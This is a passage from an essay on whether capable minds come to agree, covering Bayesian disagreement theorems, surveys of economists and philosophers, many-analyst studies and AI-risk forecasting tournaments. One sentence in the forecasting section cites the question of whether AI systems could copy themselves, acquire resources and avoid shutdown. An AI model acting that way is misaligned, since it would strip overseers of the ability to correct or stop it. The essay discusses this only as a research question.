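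In their example, Ella is 99% sure that the detector flashes for 70% of samples if the fish is there and 30% if it isn't, give or take half a percentage point. Felix is 99% sure that the figures are 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each gives a 1% chance that the detector is useless, in which case the share of flashes could be anything, whether or not the fish is there.

| Long-run share of flashes | Ella's probability that the fish is there | Felix's probability | Gap |
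|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 72% | 1/3 | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 28% | 1/3 | almost 0 | 1/3 |
| Any share outside both margins | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the share is 70%, Ella sees what she expected, and for her the evidence favours the fish by about 9,900 to 1. Felix did not expect 70%, so he concludes that the detector is useless and returns to his starting probability. The gap between their probabilities never falls below 1/3. Shrinking the doubts, the margins and the two-point difference does not close it, provided the margins don't overlap. Before they begin, each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not.

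Felix's reaction to surprising data is reasonable in itself. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, nuclear residue at three sites might convince inspectors that a country has a secret weapons programme. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere they looked, they would start to suspect their instruments.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people will still come to agree if both are certain which way the evidence points. If Ella and Felix were sure that the detector flashes for more than half the samples when the fish is there and for fewer than half when it is not, they would come to agree even without knowing the exact rates.

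If they are not certain of this, the result depends on how quickly the probability each person gives to a share falls with its distance from the one they expect. Suppose Ella now expects flashes for 60% of samples if the fish is there and 40% if it is not, while Felix expects 80% and 20%. Both start by giving the fish a probability of 1/2. The share turns out to be 60%, which is 20 points from what Felix expected with the fish and 40 points from what he expected without it. If his doubts follow a bell curve, then as they shrink, a 40-point error becomes vastly less likely than a 20-point one, so he joins Ella in concluding that the fish is there. If they instead follow a power law in which doubling the distance only divides the probability density by four, the evidence favours the fish by at most four to one, and Felix stops at 80% while Ella is almost certain. Power laws of this sort arise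 naturally when people are unsure how far wrong their own model might be.

By the same formula, the power law would leave Ella and Felix only about 0.002 apart if they expected 70% and 72%. So people with nearly the same expectations stay far apart only if their doubts have a different shape, such as the sharp-edged margins in the table. Disagreement may also take time to appear. In one calculation by Acemoglu and colleagues, with doubts of about one in a thousand, the expected gap first shrinks and starts to grow rapidly only after about thirty observations, because a few observations are too coarse to reveal small differences between people's models.

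### What greater intelligence could add

Ella and Felix already use their samples perfectly, so more skill at calculation would not help them, but a different kind of evidence would. They could open the detector and look at the wiring, or try it on water from a tank they know contains the fish. Capable minds should be good at devising such tests, which is probably the best reason to think lasting disagreements of this kind would be rarer among them.

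Real people also overlook evidence, make mistakes and fail to think of the right hypothesis. Greater intelligence should reduce all of these failures, but thinking of more hypotheses does not always lead people to agree. Dan would come to agree with Ella if he thought of exact fairness. Two people who had never thought of backwards wiring, however, would both become certain about the fish, and would begin to disagree only when that possibility occurred to them. They would have agreed more easily before then, but with less justification.

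Good reasoners can still disagree when the evidence that would settle a question is missing. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who hears the results of endless coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination. Looking at the coin would settle that, but if nobody can look, even the most intelligent mind possible can only fall back on what it thought about the denomination beforehand, and two such minds may have thought different things.

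### Certain of their own success

Belot mainly objects that Bayesians can't admit how badly they might fail. Suppose a machine prints an endless string of 0s and 1s, and we want to know whether the string eventually repeats one pattern forever. No finite part of the string can settle this. Ella assigns a probability of one-half to the digits being random, like tosses of a fair coin. She divides the other half among all the eventually repeating strings, giving nine-tenths of it to one string, nine-tenths of what remains to the next, and so on.

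Someone who knew Ella's prior could make her change her mind forever:

1. Print digits that fit one repeating string. Each new digit halves the weight of the random hypothesis but leaves that string's weight alone, so repetition soon looks more likely than not.
2. Print a digit that breaks the likeliest repeating string still in play, and keep doing this. Each break cuts the total weight of the repeating strings at least ninefold but only halves the weight of randomness, so repetition soon looks unlikely.
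3. Go back to the beginning.

Before the machine starts, the rules of probability require Ella to give zero probability to ever meeting a string that keeps her changing her mind like this. Yet Belot proves that such strings are typical, in a sense borrowed from topology, for every reasoner who never makes up their mind irrevocably on finite evidence. He adds that methods of guessing that don't use probability fail in the same way, though only Bayesians must be certain beforehand that they won't. So no amount of intelligence would remove the difficulty. Two minds reading the same string could go on changing their opinions at different times and never agree for good.

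The topological sense of "typical" can be challenged. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando mentions a standard example in which strings whose share of 1s settles at one-half count as atypical, although anyone tossing a fair coin should expect such a string. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* makes a related objection, calling Belot's criteria self-defeating because they demand extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) instead answers Belot by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Without this rule, Ella can admit some chance of failing forever.

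Belot expected some Bayesians to dismiss the troublesome strings as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. He replies that the digits would eventually refute any false description of the whole string, whereas no evidence could reveal an undetectable dream. His argument matters most for questions about an infinite future. Zaffora Blando proves that for several simpler classes of question, success is topologically typical as well as certain in the reasoner's own view.

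### Does evidence fix one rational belief?

If only one prior were rational, ideal reasoners with the same evidence would agree without waiting for more data to merge their opinions. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a given proposition. Permissivists deny this. Some think only that one person can rationally believe a claim while another, with the same evidence, suspends judgement. Willard-Kyle (2017) goes further in *Do great minds really think alike?*, arguing that two people with the same evidence can rationally reach contradictory beliefs.

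Defenders of uniqueness often object that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence lets a juror believe either that a defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she might as well toss a coin, which is a poor way to find out whether he is guilty. Permissivists answer that the juror applies her own standards, such as how much to favour simple explanations, rather than choosing at random. She believes those standards usually lead to the truth, and another juror could believe the same about different standards.

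*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* observes that permissivists need only one permissive case to refute uniqueness, and mentions belief in God as one that philosophers have proposed. *Another argument against uniqueness* (2017) relies on the principle that people may rationally believe something if they know that it would be true if they believed it. A patient might know that she will recover if she believes she will, and that she won't if she believes she won't. Either belief would be true if she held it, so on this principle she may hold either. A defender of uniqueness can reject the principle, because it lets the patient choose a belief for its results instead of the evidence for it. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers few of the questions on which minds might converge, since most facts don't depend on what anyone believes about them.

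Titelbaum and Kopec survey the debate in *The Uniqueness Thesis* and explain why each side can find the other's arguments unconvincing. But even if uniqueness is true, that alone would not show that capable minds converge. After a thousand tosses, Cora and Dan predict almost equally well. If there is a uniquely rational prior, at most one of them can have started from it, and their later forecasts will hardly help anyone tell which. A mind could be extremely capable and still have started from a prior that defenders of uniqueness would call irrational.

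The correct prior is also hard to identify. *Subjective Accuracy* describes objective Bayesians as accepting constraints on priors beyond consistency, such as the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that nobody has reason to distinguish. These constraints might leave only one permissible prior, or a class of them. Indifference by itself gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under 50 centimetres is 1/2. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

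### Simplicity as a common starting point

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious solution, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data and gives a program k bits long a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. Every hypothesis that a computer could express then gets some probability, and simpler ones, which have shorter programs, get more. Mathematicians call this weighting a universal prior. No actual mind could compute it exactly, but capable minds might approximate it.

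A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so each language gives a different universal prior. The usual defence is that the difference is limited, because any of these languages can run programs written in another if it first has a translator. If the translators between two languages take 100 bits, no hypothesis is more than 100 bits longer in one than in the other, and the two priors never differ by more than a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes such priors as differing only by a multiplicative constant. A hundred observations can overcome a factor this large. If the true hypothesis correctly predicts each answer to a series of yes-or-no questions, while its rival can only guess, the odds in its favour double with each answer.

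This is a strong argument for factual convergence. Since the priors never differ by more than a fixed factor, neither can rule out something that the other allows, which is roughly what the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that a reasoner with any universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes in predicting a string of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. The limit depends on the length of the shortest such program. Two observers who use different languages therefore can't keep making mistakes about such a string forever. But a strange enough language can delay their agreement by any amount, because there is no upper limit on the length of a translator.

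The guarantee fails when minds choose their own actions, because their actions affect what they see. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to decide how to act. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable world, but a badly chosen prior can prevent this. For example, in some programming languages, a very short program describes a world where any departure from a fixed routine brings permanent disaster. A universal prior based on such a language gives that world a high probability, so the agent keeps to the routine and never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such priors dogmatic. Two agents with different dogmatic priors could live in the same world, follow different routines and never see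 the evidence that would bring them to agree.

One could exclude contrived languages, perhaps by requiring a short translator into some standard language, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, somebody then has to choose the standard. Minds that developed in the same physical world might still have languages that translate easily into one another, so the choice of language would matter little in practice. This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

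The choice of language even affects which agents count as intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised a measure that scores an agent by its average success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different language from AIXI's own. Two researchers could therefore agree on what an agent would do in every environment and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

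## Do human experts agree more as they know more?

Studying experts lets us test whether real people, rather than ideal reasoners, come to agree about facts as they learn more. Experts are usually able people who have spent years on the same evidence. If knowledge brings minds together, they should agree more than beginners do, and their agreement should grow as evidence accumulates. Researchers have surveyed experts about their beliefs, given many of them the same data to analyse, and offered them money to change each other's minds.

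Experts who agree may still be wrong. They may have learned from the same teachers, as the two pupils learned from the same misprinted textbook. People who doubt a profession's beliefs may never join it, and those who do may harm their careers by contradicting their colleagues.

### Economists

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found little disagreement among 41 distinguished economists from seven leading American departments, despite the profession's reputation for it. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks these economists whether they agree with statements about economic questions. Across 80 statements, only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 statements none did.

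This is a generous way to count agreement. One statement was that the US central bank's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. Some 54% of the economists disagreed and 41% were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl counted this as a consensus because nobody agreed. If "uncertain" counts as a separate answer, 30% of answers across all the statements differed from the most common one.

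The economists agreed more on questions their profession had studied more. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share of contrary answers was 8 points lower. The economists were most divided over the statement that fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports of goods. Almost equal numbers agreed, disagreed and were uncertain, with no obvious division by party. There was little research on fracking at the time. Gordon and Dahl conclude that economists' prior beliefs matter mainly where evidence is scarce, as Cora's and Dan's did in their first few tosses.

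This fits the idea that experts agree more about facts as they learn more, but Gordon and Dahl compared different questions at one time rather than following the same questions as evidence came in. Researchers may write more about questions that are easier to answer. Gordon and Dahl also used their own judgement to decide which literatures were large.

They also looked for rival schools of thought and found none. Economists with doctorates from the same university were no more likely than others to agree, and neither were colleagues in the same department. On questions that might divide supporters of free markets from supporters of government intervention, the answers were consistent with everyone having the same chance of giving each reply. But with a panel of only 41, they could have missed moderate differences, and researchers who later analysed the panel's answers differently did find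 an ideological dimension.

The lack of schools of thought makes it less likely that economists simply repeat what their professors believed, but every leading department could still teach the same mistake. On the panel, pairs of young economists and pairs of old ones were slightly more likely to disagree than pairs from different generations, though chance could explain both patterns. Gordon and Dahl suggest that the young may gain by successfully challenging accepted views, while the old no longer have much to lose. If so, some economists in mid-career may agree more in public than they do in private.

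To learn whether economists' views draw together over time, we need the same questions asked repeatedly. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, put 46 propositions to members of the American Economic Association and compared the answers with surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2011. Economists could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree. To count as a strong consensus, answers had to pass three tests. At least 67% of economists had to be on one side, counting those who added a proviso as agreeing. The answers had to differ from an even three-way split by more than chance would explain. They also had to be concentrated enough, as measured by

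ε = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃) / log₂ 3

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares giving each answer. This index is 1 if economists split evenly and 0 if they all give the same answer. The limit was 0.80, so a split of 70%, 15% and 15% passes, and one of 65%, 20% and 15% just fails.

Twenty-two propositions appeared in all four surveys. Economists had a strong consensus on two of them in 1990 and on seven in 2020. Three of the five new agreements are about what somebody should do, so they may reflect economists' values as well as their factual beliefs: incomes should be more equal, the government should enforce antitrust laws vigorously, and the federal budget, if it is balanced, should be balanced over the business cycle instead of every year. The other two are plainly factual. Economists now agree that taxes and spending can stimulate a weak economy, and they reject the claim that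 weakening the Environmental Protection Agency would make the economy more efficient.

Economists have not moved steadily towards agreement on individual questions. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each of four factual propositions, with or without a proviso.

| Proposition | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare | 95 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
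| Tax cuts or public spending significantly stimulate an economy that is not fully employed | 91 | 86 | 81 | 94 |
| A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 82 | 73 | 74 | 65 |
| A large trade deficit has an adverse effect on the economy | 67 | 51 | 63 | 35 |

Economists agreed less about the minimum wage in 2020 than in 1990, despite three more decades of research. They could still be closer to the truth if they had been too confident in 1990. The majority view on trade deficits reversed between 2011 and 2020, so the majority was wrong in one of those years unless large deficits themselves became less harmful. The majority was also larger in 2020, so a measure of consensus would show progress even if the 2011 majority was right.

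Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts, but they have not tested this. Changes in economists' politics could also explain them. In the 2020 survey, 47% of economists called themselves liberal or very liberal, and 11% conservative or very conservative. The earlier surveys did not report political views, so the surveys can't show how much the profession's politics have changed. Only about 22% of the members who received the survey gave usable answers, and those members had already said they were willing to take part in survey research.

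### Able people outside the profession

If economists' views are correct, intelligent people who are not economists should tend to share them. In Caplan's *What Makes People Think Like Economists?*, education appeared to be the best predictor of sharing economists' views, but more educated people also tend to be more intelligent. In *Intelligence makes people think like economists*, Caplan and Miller (2010) separated the two using the General Social Survey, a large poll of Americans that includes a short test of verbal ability. Once they took the test scores into account, intelligence was the best predictor and education was second.

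More intelligent people were more likely to share economists' favourable view of markets, foreign trade and foreign workers, to see a benefit in producing the same goods with fewer workers, and to be optimistic about the economy. Caplan explained in Econlib's *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists* that intelligence was the strongest predictor overall because it had a substantial effect in all four categories of belief, though it was not the strongest in any one of them. Political party, ideology and being male all predicted views on markets better, for instance.

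Caplan and Miller took this as another reason to think economists are right and the public is wrong. *Higher intelligence associated with "thinking like an economist"* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that they accepted a warning from the psychologist Shane Frederick. Copying the financial decisions of people with high cognitive ability may be wise, but someone choosing between an apple and an orange has no reason to care that Einstein preferred apples. Their argument therefore works only for questions that have a right answer.

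Even for those questions, it assumes that able people reached their views partly independently of economists. But many able people took courses or read newspapers that passed on what economists think. They may also have safer jobs, which would make foreign competition look less threatening. Controlling for years of education removes only some of these influences. The survey also compares different people, so it can't show that anyone's beliefs would change if they became more able.

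Nordhaus and Rivers compared more than 2,000 members of the American public with the Chicago panel. They found that most people were at best modestly informed about major economic questions, and associated this with ideological, political and religious views that conflict with the economists' consensus. These views varied by question and group, much more than a simple left-right divide would suggest. This resembles the earlier argument about multiple-choice questions, that minds can go wrong in many different ways.

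### Philosophers

Philosophers are as highly educated as economists and argue for a living, but they agree much less. In 2009, the PhilPapers Survey put 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking tradition, at 99 leading departments. About 47% replied. Only one view, that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken, was held by more than 80% of respondents. On 23 of the questions, no position reached 60%. For example, 57% said the mind is physical and 27% said it is not, while 39% said abstract objects such as numbers exist and 38% said they do not.

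A second survey in 2020 found that philosophers' views had changed little. Of 7,685 philosophers in a larger target group, 1,785 completed it. Among departments comparable to those in the first survey, no position gained or lost more than 7.5 percentage points relative to its rivals in eleven years. Among philosophers who answered both times, most changes were under 2 points. In 2020, philosophers also answered a question about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, which the uniqueness thesis denies. About 70% of those who answered thought they can, and 19% thought they can't.

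Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, proposes taking the questions that seemed important at some time in the past and asking how much agreement on them has grown since. Today's open questions are an unfair test, because a question seems important to a field partly because people still disagree about it. He uses the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and had come close on almost none.

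Chalmers concludes that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He argues that philosophers have converged less on any answers, true or false, and that scientists' agreement is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth. He accepts that philosophy has made some progress. For example, philosophers largely agree that knowledge is more than justified true belief, and they are often good at showing that a particular theory fails.

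One objection is that questions leave philosophy once people know how to answer them, so the ones that remain will always look hopeless. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic and economics separated from it later. Chalmers replies that this would explain why philosophers disagree, but wouldn't show that they agree more than they seem to. He also thinks that the questions other fields have taken over since 1809 are too small a share of philosophy's big questions to close the gap in agreement. The objection still matters for predicting whether capable minds will agree, because it implies that people won't agree on some questions until somebody finds a way to test the answers, and that no one can tell in advance which questions those are.

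There are no PhilPapers Surveys from 1809 or 1909, so the historical comparison rests partly on Chalmers's knowledge of his subject. Where agreement has grown, it is also unclear whether this is progress. Atheism has become much more common among philosophers over two centuries, and Chalmers notes that a theist would call this a step backwards. The views of specialists do not settle the matter. In the 2009 survey, over two-thirds of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 15% of all respondents. They may have studied the arguments and found them persuasive, but religious people are also probably more inclined to choose the field.

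### Many teams with the same data

Experts in a survey may disagree because they have seen different evidence. To rule this out, researchers have given many teams the same data. In one project, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images the same way, and that their choices affected their conclusions.

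In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of social scientists use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams produced the same set of numbers.

Competent people can get opposite answers from the same figures. Suppose that in one country immigrants rise from 10% to 12% of the population while support for social programmes falls from 80% to 78%. In another country, immigrants rise from 2% to 4% while support falls from 60% to 58%. A team that compares the two countries finds more support where there are more immigrants. A team that follows each country over time finds that support falls as immigration rises. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about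 which comparison shows the effect of immigration. Ella and Felix disagreed in much the same way about what their detector's flashes meant.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses instead of one. They could choose among different measures of immigration and six kinds of social policy, including pensions, housing and health care. If immigration reduces support for public housing but not for pensions, two teams can report different results and both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to imitate an ordinary situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

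Both points seem right. The range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed about any single fact. But someone who read only one team's paper would not have known how much the answer depended on that team's choices.

### Politics and research design

Political views could explain why the teams made different choices. Before the teams began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used these answers to study 158 of the researchers, who formed 71 teams and estimated 1,253 statistical models.

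Teams that favoured immigration found that it significantly increased support for social programmes in 5.9% of their models and significantly reduced it in 2.8%. Teams that opposed immigration found a significant increase in 3.7% of their models and a significant reduction in 11.9%. Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups' estimates to five decisions about research design. Other researchers in the project had reviewed each design without knowing whose it was, and had given lower marks to teams with strong views in either direction than to moderate teams.

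The average estimates of the two groups were close, however, at 0.014 and −0.019. The gap became large and statistically significant only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the academic disciplines of each team's members. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error produced this result. The adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, so a team that is alone in its category drops out. Four teams dropped out, which removed 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect was no longer significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran showed no detectable effect of ideology.

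Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they say that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and that nothing in the criticism requires them to change their conclusions. Whoever is right about the coding, an effect that appears in so few reasonable versions of the analysis is weak evidence of political bias. Even in Borjas and Breznau's own main analysis, ideology and all their other variables together account for only about 7% of the variation in the estimates, so most of the teams' disagreement must have had other sources, such as different ideas about how to do the statistics.

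### Numeracy and political facts

Political views might distort judgment more among ordinary citizens, and greater ability might make the distortion worse. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues (2017) tested this with about 1,100 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Some participants saw results from an imaginary skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
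|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Rashes improved in about 75% of the patients who used the cream, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the figures are evidence against the cream working. Looking only at the largest number in the table, 223, can lead people to conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime fell or rose in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban in one version of each table but not in the other.

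People who were good with numbers usually did better when the subject was skin cream, whatever their politics. When the subject was guns, numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited the participant's political side. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not, and for highly numerate people the gap was 45 points. On this evidence, more able people disagreed more about a matter of fact because they used their ability selectively.

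Later studies have cast doubt on this result. Persson, Andersson, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment on a large scale with criteria fixed beforehand and did not find good evidence for the original result. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, but this tendency did not grow steadily with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

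These replications remove most of the reason to think that numerical ability makes people disagree more. But if partisans favour answers that suit their politics to the same degree however numerate they are, greater numeracy does not make them agree more either, at least on politically charged questions that they answer quickly and without consequences.

People may favour congenial answers because of their existing beliefs as well as their motives. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, point out that members of different parties usually begin with different factual beliefs. Someone who already has reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may sensibly look harder for flaws in a study that suggests they don't. In the paper's experiments, more sophisticated reasoners relied more heavily on their existing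 beliefs, but there was no sign that sophistication strengthened the direct influence of party loyalty.

Whether people agree more as they know more depends heavily on the subject. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, used the same national poll as Caplan and Miller. They found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and education were more divided along political or religious lines about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. They were not more divided about nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become tied to political or religious identity. Because scientists regard evolution and the Big Bang as settled, the division over them is also evidence against a simple link between knowledge and agreement on the truth.

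### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

In most of these studies, people had little reason to listen to anyone who disagreed with them. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer and autumn of 2022, people could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The participants were 80 specialists, many of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their estimates.

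Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report the medians at the end of the tournament.

| Event before 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humans become extinct, or nearly so, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction, or nearly so | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Specialists could safely predict that a superforecaster's next estimate would still be lower than theirs. Aumann's theorem rules out such predictable disagreement between Bayesians with a common prior.

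The two groups differed in how their members were selected as well as in what they knew. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career studying it, so we would expect specialists in extinction to be worried about it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events that resolve within months or a few years, where expecting little change often works well. Selection could therefore explain why specialists tend to worry and superforecasters tend to expect little change. We can't tell from the extinction forecasts themselves which habit is better for forecasting the rest of the century.

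In 2025 the institute scored the shorter-range forecasts that had come due. The specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. The four measures all depend on the same general progress, so these misses are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. People who did better on the short-range forecasts did not share a distinctive view of the risk of extinction, so their record gives little help in choosing between the long-range estimates.

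The institute then tried to find out why the disagreement had lasted. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading each other's arguments and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had hardly moved, at 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

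Each side could describe the other's reasons, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Their expectations for the next few years did not differ greatly either. The short-term question whose answer would have narrowed the gap most was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. So AI could advance as fast as it has since then without bringing the two sides together.

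They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wide range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before believing in an unprecedented event. The worried participants thought that a new kind of intelligence made such events much more likely. These assumptions work like priors, and people can hold them for decades before there is enough evidence to decide between them. The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it shows how such a dispute works but not how common it is.

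### Where experts come to agree

Quick feedback seems to help experts agree. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will soon know whether it fell. Philosophers of mind and forecasters of extinction get no such quick check. Economists fall in between, because they have plenty of data but can seldom rerun an economy to see what a different policy would have done. This ranking matches how much the groups agree, although nobody has tested the link between feedback and agreement across many fields.

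Shared methods also help experts agree. The economists on the Chicago panel work within one tradition and mostly agree about what counts as good evidence. Many of the immigration researchers were also trained in statistics, but the data allowed so many defensible comparisons that they still reached different answers. Philosophers disagree even about method. In the 2020 survey, half of those who answered counted intuition among the most useful philosophical methods, and 29% rejected it.

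The difference between skin cream and gun control suggests that the public agrees more when political stakes are low, but low stakes are a poorer guide to agreement among experts. Few voters care whether numbers exist, but philosophers are split almost evenly on the question. Tariffs are a major political issue, yet 95% of economists agree that they usually reduce general welfare. The Chicago panel was most divided over a forecast about exports, on which the parties had no obvious sides.

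Shared methods and low stakes can lead people to agree on something false. Many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about how hard certain problems are to solve, until OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Feedback, by contrast, can break up a mistaken agreement as well as create a correct one. Agreement among experts is therefore good evidence that they are right if they have had many chances to be visibly wrong, but without such chances it may reflect their training and who chose to join the field more than the truth.

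## Do emotional attachments follow from factual beliefs?

Suppose that capable minds did come to agree about the facts. According to the full convergence position, they would then come to have the same attachments too. The argument has three steps:

1. A sufficiently capable mind settles the facts about the things it might care about.
2. Attachments rest on beliefs about their objects.
3. So once such a mind has settled the facts, its attachments settle too, and they match those of any other mind as capable.

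Most of the dispute is over what it means for attachments to rest on beliefs. The argument works only if attachments depend on beliefs alone, because then two minds with the same beliefs must have the same attachments. If attachments also depend on something else, such as what a mind already wants or whom it grew up with, two minds can share every belief and still love different things, as the two parents do.

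### Pearce and the early Yudkowsky

David Pearce (2012), a British philosopher who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, comes close to this argument in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He argues that a "full-spectrum superintelligence", which could understand every possible first-person point of view, would care about everyone who can suffer. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who watch a hand touch someone else's face feel the touch on their own. He argues that someone who felt your pain as their own could not wantonly hurt you. He accepts that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer. But he thinks that people who are indifferent to others fail to grasp what others' experience is like, and that this is true of ordinary people as well as sociopaths.

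Pearce allows that a powerful machine might not be kind. He doubts that digital computers could be conscious, and says that one might fill the universe with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. Such a machine could be very intelligent if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, but Pearce's definition is more demanding. In remarks quoted in *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016), he says that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant, and that a mind is ignorant if it doesn't understand that other subjects of experience are real. This makes the link between intelligence and caring partly a matter of definition.

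The rest of Pearce's argument depends on how a mind represents other people's feelings. G Gordon Worley, commenting on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from Pearce's chapter, objected that humans understand others using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might not. A mind that used another method could predict your pain perfectly and feel nothing. Even a mind that did feel your pain could get rid of the feeling without helping you, as people do when they switch off distressing news.

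The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once held a related view about morality. In an online discussion, he wrote that if something really is the objectively moral thing to do, we can rely on superintelligent minds to be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky, 1998). He therefore wanted programmers to make AI look for correct answers instead of giving it particular values. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have, but its makers would also have to give it a strong desire to live by that system.

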